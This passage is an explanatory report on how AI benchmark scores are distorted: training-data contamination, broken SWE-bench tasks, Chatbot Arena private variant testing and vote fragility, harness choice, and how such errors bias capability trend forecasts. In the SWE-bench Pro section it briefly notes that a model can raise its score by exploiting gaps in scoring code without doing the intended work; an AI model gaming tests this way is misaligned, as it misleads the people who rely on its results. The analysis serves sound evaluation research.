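A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates, based on the search, which had suggested that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. The researchers made four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR tasks and mixed them into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fine-tuned on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen MuSR tasks than versions fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse late in training.

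This level of duplication is realistic for MBPP, but the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore estimates what would happen if MuSR were as widely duplicated as MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Scores would probably rise less on a benchmark of unusual or newly written problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues warn that readers could easily mistake their work for a "debunking" of AI capabilities and become complacent about the near-term effects of AI. They conclude that the benchmark gains are partly shallow, but not illusory. They also consider the objection that developers may not need broad generalization if they can include all common tasks in the training data. A model trained this way could be very useful, but its benchmark score would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar work.

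### Practice on the same kind of task

Test-task training means training on material of the same kind as a benchmark's tasks, without using the tasks themselves. The model tested on the unseen half of MuSR had received such training, since it had practised on problems from the same source. A developer can do this openly by collecting thousands of school mathematics problems before a mathematics test. The model may gain real skill, just as a student learns some mathematics by working through past papers. The skill is narrow to the extent that it doesn't help with mathematics in another form.

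An early attempt to detect such preparation focused on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators shown five problems, one of them new, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new test was not harder.

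Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models' scores did not drop. Their developers may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model, was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

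The researchers then tested whether the drops came from copies of GSM8K in the training data. A model that has trained on a text tends to assign it a higher probability. Models that assigned the GSM8K test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the test a fairly low probability. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet those models' scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that practice on similar problems, or choosing the final version of a model by its GSM8K score, may explain some of the drops.

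Because the new problems closely imitate the old ones, the test is better at detecting overfitting to the exact GSM8K problems than at detecting practice on that style of problem. A model trained heavily on short arithmetic word problems would do well on both sets. Researchers have also used fitted trends to test whether such practice explains the rise in scores over the years.

### Choosing a training recipe by its results

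Developers can raise a benchmark score without training on tasks that resemble the test if they use the benchmark to decide how to train. They might train a small model on each of several collections of web text and keep the collection that produces the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes this as common practice in selecting pretraining data. For example, the developers of DCLM, a widely used method for filtering web text, used benchmark results to choose their examples of good text.

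Researchers at Apple made this indirect targeting explicit. They ranked web documents by their similarity to examples from the published training sets of ten benchmarks, kept the closest ones, and trained models on them. They did not use the test tasks to choose documents, and they removed text that overlapped with the tests. Across more than 500 models, training on the targeted data took slightly less than half the compute to reach the same benchmark performance as training on data chosen by DCLM's filter.

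Models trained on documents selected for ten benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. When the researchers selected documents for 39 different benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat models trained on ordinarily filtered data on the original ten. Much of the gain must therefore have been a general improvement from better data. Researchers can estimate how much by comparing scores on the benchmarks used for selection with scores on benchmarks that had no influence on it.

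Choosing training recipes by their results also favours lucky ones, so the winner's curse applies to recipes as well as models. A recipe that was only lucky would lose its advantage on new tasks of the same kind, while one that suits the benchmark's style would lose it only on a different benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Training on a test raises scores, and mistakes in the test can lower them. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

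The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems they checked. Many of the automated tests accept only one way of writing the solution. In one case, a correct solution fails unless it contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description. For one problem, the tests cover three separate faults, but only one is described.

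The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so slower progress near the top could reflect faulty tests as much as the models' limits.

Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out. That parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than the gap between most neighbouring models on the leaderboard. A model may also have guessed some of the hidden requirements, so contamination may not account for all 6.2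 points.

To test for memorization more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answers. This is good evidence that all three had trained on some of the material. But it does not show how much that training raised each model's score, and a model with better recall would look more contaminated even if all three had seen the same data.

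OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher identified 27.4% of the public tasks as broken, and software engineers identified 34.1%. Both groups reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious, so the audit could have missed faults in the other tasks.

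Most of the faults make a task harder to pass, but some make it easier. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. More generally, a model can raise its score by exploiting gaps in the scoring code without doing the intended work.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers found that about 25% of the tasks were broken in some way other than weak tests. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 75%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original fix. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro in footnotes to their model launches. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

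### How unequal preparation changes the order

Training towards a benchmark reorders models only when some gain more than others, so some researchers recommend giving all models equal preparation before testing. Invented scores for Heron and Kestrel on four benchmarks can illustrate this. Suppose Heron's developer trained it on a large set of instruction-following exercises, and Kestrel's did not.

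| Benchmark | Heron | Kestrel | Heron's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.0 | 60.5 | +1.5 |
| Programming | 58.0 | 60.0 | −2.0 |
| Science questions | 64.0 | 66.0 | −2.0 |
| Following instructions | 85.0 | 76.0 | +9.0 |
| Average of all four | 67.3 | 65.6 | +1.6 |
| Average without following instructions | 61.3 | 62.2 | −0.8 |

Heron has the higher average across all four benchmarks but falls behind when the last one is dropped. This happens whenever a model's lead on one benchmark is larger than the sum of its leads on all of them, counting deficits as negative. Here the lead is 9 points and the sum is 6.5. Adding more questions would not settle the order, because the two averages could both be exact and still rank the models differently. The order depends on whether Heron's 9-point lead on the last benchmark belongs in a measure of overall capability.

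Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined how much this kind of choice affects a real leaderboard. They used almost 88 million answers from 4,287 models submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. The questions came from six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning.

Their statistical model assumes that each answer depends on a general ability, which they call the general factor, and on a separate skill for that benchmark:

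P(correct) = σ(a·g + c·s − b)

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its additional skill on the benchmark, and b is the difficulty of the question. The weights a and c measure how strongly the answer depends on each ability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the total into a probability. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the effects of model size, type of tuning and contributor (roughly, who submitted the model). They then ranked the models by g and compared that ranking with the published leaderboard.

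The two rankings agreed well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 43 models in the top 1%, only one stayed there. If the two sets of scores had followed a joint normal distribution with the same rank correlation, about half of the top 1% would have stayed.

One possible explanation is that people tuned the top models especially hard for these six benchmarks. Another is that many entries were variants or mixtures of the same few models, so a single adjustment could have moved a whole group down together. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than 42 independent changes would be. A lower position under g also does not prove that a model's published score was false. Skill at following instructions is useful, even if it does not make a model better at mathematics.

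The results suggest that preparation can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Models with instruction tuning were stronger in the skill specific to the instruction-following benchmark but weaker in the one specific to MuSR. These are correlations across models that also differed in other ways, and the leaderboard's information about tuning was sometimes unreliable. Hardy and colleagues caution that this type of statistical model tends to exaggerate the general factor when applied to data on people, and nobody knows whether it does the same for AI models.

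The relationship between ability (g) and model size was much steadier than the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues rated the reliability of its slope from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the slope does not vary. The slope for g scored 0.97, while the slope for the published scores reached only 0.53 because it varied with the benchmark, the contributor and the model's design. The two figures were calculated differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

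## How the choice of what to submit and report changes rankings

A developer can move up a leaderboard without changing its model. It can test several versions privately and publish only the best score, or enter a version it never releases to the public. On ordinary benchmarks, it can report the result from the harness that suits its model best. The best-documented cases come from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

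### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena started in May 2023 as a university project, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) described it as one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and wrote that people judge billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

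Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests that works much like chess ratings. Each model i has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers it to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and it counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It then multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adds a constant, which gives the four-digit ratings on the leaderboard. In terms of the ratings R, the formula becomes

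P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes. A 50-point lead means 57%, and a 10-point lead 51%.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. Arena set the scale by fixing the rating of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A rating of 1,300 shows only how often voters are likely to prefer that model to the others on the list, so it has no meaning on its own, unlike a score of 62% on a mathematics test.

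Chance affects these ratings, as it does any score. For evenly matched models, the standard error of β after n votes is 2/√n, which is about 347/√n on the rating scale, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how companies used Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. Their data covered 243 models from 42 providers and about 2 million battles, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a vote. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

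They found that some providers entered many unreleased variants of a model under code names, saw the ratings, and made only one variant public. The published data left these variants out. To count them, the team sampled about 5,900 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model what it was and who had trained it.

Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. On the main leaderboard, Google had 10, Amazon had seven, and Cohere had four, which the team had entered for its own experiments. OpenAI had three, counting one on the image leaderboard, and xAI had one. Academic laboratories had none.

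These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. LMArena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. Another 14 variants gave no usable answer. Meta's count is also probably higher than usual, because the sampling ended just before Meta released Llama 4.

Private testing distorts the ratings because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that votes are an unbiased sample of an AI model's performance. The votes for any one variant may well be unbiased, but when a developer publishes only the highest rating among its variants, that rating tends to be too high because of the winner's curse.

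Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200. Publishing the best of 20 raised the expected rating by about 50 points. A summary passage in the same paper instead gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. The two figures cannot come from the same assumptions. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. In another simulation, a weaker family of models ranked above a stronger one because its developer could choose from several variants while the competitor had a single entry.

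Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the ratings of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

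The team then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. One pair is not enough to show how much release candidates usually differ.

### Access to prompts and votes

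Private testing also gives a company data. A provider that hosts its own model can record every prompt that Arena sends it. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a provider testing an unreleased model also received the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%.

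Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times to test the effect of such data. Each run used the same amount of training, but the share of examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. An AI judge compared each resulting model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

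| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell slightly. This looks like the narrow skill that comes from practising on one kind of task. But multiple-choice scores would hardly reflect an improvement in answering open-ended requests. A test with open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have been more informative.

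### The operators' reply

LMArena's operators disputed most of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They also defended private testing in principle, saying in a statement on X reported by The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer.

Some of the disagreement is about who could take part in private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answers that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider may enter as many variants as the system can handle. Large companies enter more variants because they build more. LMArena also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Both accounts can be true, since a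 public rule can still benefit mainly the companies that notice it and have dozens of variants to test.

LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, and gave 40.9% instead. The two sides counted different things. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

LMArena objects that the fine-tuning experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so a doubled win rate there does not mean a doubled win rate among human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on existing models, and it may not hold for a model trained on this type of prompt. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Arena data helps, but the size of the benefit on the real leaderboard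 is unknown.

The most important dispute is over how many points private testing adds. LMArena says the simulated boost depends entirely on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It calculates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, which disappear as new votes come in. It says any larger boost has to come from a better model.

A short calculation shows how far both sides are right. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of s, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, as it does after 3,000 votes. If both follow normal distributions, the best of 50 variants beats the average variant by

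2.25 × √(s² + 6.3²)

points, where 2.25 is the expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws. On average, a fraction s²/(s² + 6.3²) of this advantage is real and the rest is luck.

| True spread of the variants (s) | Average advantage of the best of 50 | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Luck adds at most 14 points, which is close to LMArena's estimate. Singh and colleagues get 18 for identical variants because their formula slightly overstates the maximum. When the advantage is large, nearly all of it reflects a real preference among voters for the chosen variant. But a company with 50 attempts still finishes 47 points ahead of an equally skilled company with one attempt, and new votes would remove only 4 of those points.

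If the old votes stay in the calculation, new votes also reduce the effect of luck more slowly than LMArena's wording suggests. If the variants were identical, the 14 points would shrink to about 9 after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000.

LMArena correctly notes that the ratings of the two identical Aya models had overlapping intervals. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer with two noisy ratings can keep the higher one, and they never claimed that the copies differed in quality.

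### A tested model that the public never gets

In the cases discussed so far, the developer releases the variant with the best rating. Anyone can then use the model that voters liked, and its rating is at worst a little too high. With Llama 4, however, Meta released a different variant from the one that voters had rated highly.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it had entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Arena's leaderboard. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of its battles, said they would add the downloadable version of Maverick, and promised to change their rules.

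More votes could not have corrected this rating, because they would have measured the customised model more precisely. The rating could have been exactly right for that model and still have misled anyone who downloaded Maverick because of it. Because Meta had built the experimental version, a forecaster may still treat its rating as evidence of how well a developer could appeal to voters at that date, though not of what the public could use.

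Arena's rules now cover both cases, though unequally. Its 30 April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a model onto the leaderboard before general release only if the provider confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version from October 2026, keeps these conditions and requires the model to be available worldwide.

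Private testing continues, and several of the changes that Singh and colleagues called for are missing from the policy.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results for unreleased models to the provider privately, and the provider may withdraw a model |
| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit beyond what the system can handle |
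| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena decides which models to retire |
| Show users the pairs of models whose order is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

If Arena collected a model's votes before release, it marks the rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had planned to do this only when a provider tested more than ten variants in parallel. Readers can see from the mark that luck may have affected the old votes, but not how many other variants the developer tried.

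The recommendation on retired models matters because retiring a model can change the order of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts also kept changing. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model retired early keeps a rating based on the old mix, and its old results still affect the ratings of the models it was compared with.

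The team simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, one common early on and the other later. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. The simulation shows that the effect can occur, but real reorderings are probably milder because the simulated win rates were extreme (one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second).

### Two votes out of 57,477

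Companies' choices about what to submit and report matter most when the leading models have nearly equal scores, as they often do on Arena. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated all the ratings. The recalculation confirms each ranking change they report, but the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking.

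| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

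In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moves it past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. An upset like this has an unusually strong influence on a rating because the loser's chance of losing was so small under the rating formula.

The result is less alarming than the percentage makes it seem. The method deliberately picks the most damaging votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never change anything. Two votes also barely move the rating of a model with thousands of battles, so the two leaders must have been practically tied. That is unsurprising, since they were successive versions of the same OpenAI model. Basketball ratings are fragile in the same way.

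Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it also has only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. A wider gap between their ratings could explain the result on its own, since Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are harder to overturn when the ratings are further apart.

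A deliberate attack needs more votes, but Min and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, showed that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking.

Arena now shows a rank spread beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst positions consistent with the confidence intervals of that model and its rivals. The spread is a better guide than the rank alone, but Huang and colleagues found cases where, after removing a small share of the votes, the top model in an earlier ranking based on such intervals no longer led alone.

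### Choosing the harness

On benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks, developers usually run the tests themselves and decide which results to announce. They can choose the harness and leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly. Researchers can study these omissions by comparing the reported benchmarks with the unreported ones.

Reiter (2025) describes a dispute about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on it and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark by adapting the set-up to o1. He concedes that the adaptation could perhaps be justified, but says it made comparison with other systems on the leaderboard meaningless. Both scores may be accurate for the set-ups that produced them.

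Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Many pairs of harnesses will differ by less. But less than half a point separated the top three entries on the February 2026 leaderboard, so a better harness could put an unchanged model in the lead.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported a larger gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra:

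- 62.7% in its Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and which the foundation uses to compare models
- 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, meaning the text it has available while it works

The 37-point difference cannot be progress over time, because both scores are for the same model on the same day. The Standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with a competitor, while the other is closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. Neither harness is fully neutral, since even a common set-up can suit one model better than another.

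The problem for forecasters arises when the harness changes between one release and the next. Suppose Heron's developer releases a successor, Heron 2, in January 2027, together with a better harness. If someone ran both models in both harnesses, the scores might be these:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 62 | 68 |
| Heron 2 | 65 | 71 |

The developer announced a score of 62 for Heron and now 71 for Heron 2. A reader sees a gain of 9 points in six months, but the new model contributed only 3 of them and the new harness contributed the other 6. Nobody outside the company could work out this split from the two announced scores alone.

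The gain does not always split cleanly between the model and the harness. If Heron had scored 63 in the new harness, switching to Heron 2 would add 3 points in the old harness and 8 in the new one. The new harness would then help mainly because Heron 2 can make use of it. This is likely when a harness lets a model work for longer or manage more information, since a weak model may benefit little from either.

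A change in the scoring rules has the same effect as a new harness. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one from 12 October 2026, on a leaderboard that measures how AI agents deal with failed commands. The old rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors that other commands concealed. Arena now has an AI judge look at the purpose and outcome of each command. The new scores are probably more accurate, but comparing them with the old ones would mix changes in the agents with changes in the scoring rules.

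A forecaster who wants to know what people will be able to do with AI should count improvements in harnesses, because users benefit from them too. Someone who wants to know how fast the models themselves are improving needs scores that all come from the same harness. A single change of harness would add one jump to the published series, but if developers improve the harness with every release, the gains spread over the whole series and look like steady progress in the models.

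## When errors in scores carry over into a trend

Sampling luck, training towards the test and selective reporting can all reorder a leaderboard. It seems to follow that trends built on the same scores are unreliable too. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Leaderboard scores contain errors.
2. These errors are often larger than the gaps between neighbouring models, so the order of those models is unreliable.
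3. Forecasters fit their trends to the same scores.
4. Therefore the trends are unreliable.

The premises are often true, as the closely grouped top scores on SWE-bench Verified show. But the conclusion does not follow, because a ranking compares models at one date and a slope compares scores from different dates. Heron, the hypothetical model that scored 62%, leads its rival Kestrel by 1.5 points, while the frontier rose by 31 points in the 18 months before Heron's release. A 2-point error in Heron's score is larger than its lead but only about a fifteenth of the rise.

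The argument also requires that errors in late scores differ systematically from those in early ones. This is sometimes true, and it makes the trend wrong even if the ranking is right.

### From score error to slope error

Let t be a model's release date, c its capability and e the error in its score, so that the reported score is y = c + e. The error includes benchmark-specific gain, noise and the effect of selection. The least-squares slope is

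slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where a bar marks the average over all the scores in the fit. Replacing y with c + e splits the slope into two parts:

fitted slope = slope of capability + Σ(t − t̄)(e − ē) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Sørensen (2025), in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, uses the same algebra to find the error of a regression slope in general. Dividing the top and bottom of the last term by the number of scores gives

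slope error = covariance of score error with date / variance of date

The covariance is positive if errors tend to be larger in later scores than in earlier ones, and negative if they tend to be smaller. The average error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

In the Heron example, the four frontier scores are half a year apart, and the formula gives each a fixed weight. One point of error in the latest score adds 0.6 points a year to the slope, and one point in the January 2026 score adds 0.2. The same error in the July 2025 score subtracts 0.2, and in the January 2025 score it subtracts 0.6. The weights add up to zero, so equal errors in all four scores leave the slope unchanged.

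| Scores inflated by 4 points | Slope error, in points a year |
|---|---|
| All four | 0 |
| The latest three | +2.4 |
| The latest two | +3.2 |
| Only the latest | +2.4 |

A one-off inflation of scores therefore distorts this trend most if it begins halfway through the series. If the inflation instead grows steadily by g points a year, the slope is too steep by exactly g points a year.

### Why random noise does little harm

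Independent noise does not tend to rise or fall with date, so its expected covariance with date is zero. *Simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) explains this without algebra. A regression already allows for scatter around the line, and independent error in the scores only adds to it.

*Measurement Error 1* (Williams, 2015) uses 500 artificial observations to show how random error in an outcome affects an estimated slope. The error made up 36% of the outcome's variance, yet the slope was 0.35 with and without it. The slope's standard error rose from 0.016 to 0.023. Williams built the data so that the error was uncorrelated with the other variables. In real data, some correlation arises by chance, and the larger standard error allows for that.

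With only four scores, chance can still affect the trend. If each frontier score had an independent error of 3.4 points, like Heron's, the fitted slope of 20.2 points a year would have a standard error of about 3 points a year from this source alone. With eight half-yearly scores, the standard error would fall to about 1 point a year. The longer history would not help determine whether Heron is better than Kestrel.

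Noise on the horizontal axis does bias the slope, because it spreads the points sideways and flattens the line. In Williams's example, adding the same proportion of error to the predictor instead of the outcome reduced the slope from 0.35 to 0.22. Release dates are known to the day, so this hardly affects trends over time. But forecasters who plot scores against training compute often have to rely on outside estimates of compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 selected models and found no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model in the sample that was released in 2026. A fit that omits these models also depends on which companies choose to publish.

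### Errors that grow with date or ability

Training towards a benchmark can produce an error that grows over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how contamination makes apparent progress on a benchmark diverge in rate from actual progress on the skill. Spiesberger and colleagues raise the related possibility that gains come partly from the growing amount of training text, since a larger amount is more likely to contain close equivalents of any given task. But they searched the training data of only one model, so their results do not show how fast any such inflation grows each year.

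The error in a score may also depend on how good the model is. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, compared earnings reported in a German survey with employers' records and found that the reporting errors were negatively correlated with true earnings. If the error in an outcome equals δ times its true value, plus independent noise, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by (1 + δ). Inflation worth 10% of every model's true score would therefore make progress look 10% faster. *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020) warns that errors can also depend nonlinearly on the true value, and that ignoring this biases the results.

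Memorization can have the opposite effect. Suppose every model, old and new, has memorized the answers to 10% of a benchmark's tasks. A model that would otherwise solve 30% of the tasks gains 7 points, because it already knew how to solve some of the memorized ones. A model that would otherwise solve 80% gains only 2 points. In general, a model with ability p that has memorized a share m of the tasks scores

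m + (1 − m)p

so the slope is too low by the proportion m, here 10%. Contamination makes progress look faster only if the memorized share grows quickly enough to outweigh this.

### How far a forecast date can move

Forecasters often use a trend to estimate when models will reach a threshold. If the trend is a straight line, the wait is the number of points left to the threshold divided by the yearly rise. The next table is based on a true score of 40 that rises by 10 points a year and a threshold of 80.

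| Inflation in the scores | Reported score now | Reported rise a year | Forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 4.0 years |
| 4 points at every date | 44 | 10 | 3.6 years |
| Grew by 2 points a year to reach 4 | 44 | 12 | 3.0 years |

If inflation affects all of today's models equally, their ranking is the same in every row, and the last two rows also have the same reported score. A forecaster who knew only that current scores were 4 points too high could not tell whether the forecast was off by 0.4 years or a full year.

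The error from the slope also grows with the distance to the threshold. With the threshold 40 points away, the steeper slope accounts for 0.6 of the missing year. On a scale without a maximum, if the threshold were 100 points away, the slope error would be 1.6 years, while the level error would still be 0.4 years.

Checking the forecast against later scores may not reveal the mistake. If inflation keeps growing by 2 points a year, the reported score will reach 80 after three years, as the line predicts. The true score will then be 70 and will take another year to reach 80, so the forecast is a year early about the capability. The forecast would visibly fail only if inflation grew at a different rate. If inflation stayed at 4 points, for example, the reported score after three years would be 74 instead of 80.

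### Stable rankings with wrong trends

Whether a ranking is stable depends mostly on how far apart the models' scores are, and whether a trend is sound depends on how the errors in those scores change over time. A ranking can be stable or unstable whether or not the trend is sound, as these invented cases show.

| | Trend sound | Trend wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking stable | Heron leads Kestrel by 15 points, and every score since the first is 4 points too high | Heron leads by 15 points, and all developers gain 2 more points each year from training towards the test |
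| Ranking unstable | Heron leads by 1.5 points on 200 problems, and the scores contain only independent noise | Heron leads by 1.5 points, and developers improve the harness with every release while the forecaster credits the models |

Hardy and colleagues' analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard is close to a real example of an unstable ranking with a sound trend, although their trend was across model sizes rather than over time.

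A wrong trend is harder to notice when the ranking is stable. The more evenly developers train towards a benchmark, the less that training affects the ranking of models released at the same time, because it raises their scores by similar amounts. It still inflates a new model's score relative to that of a model from three years earlier, so the trend looks steeper than it should.

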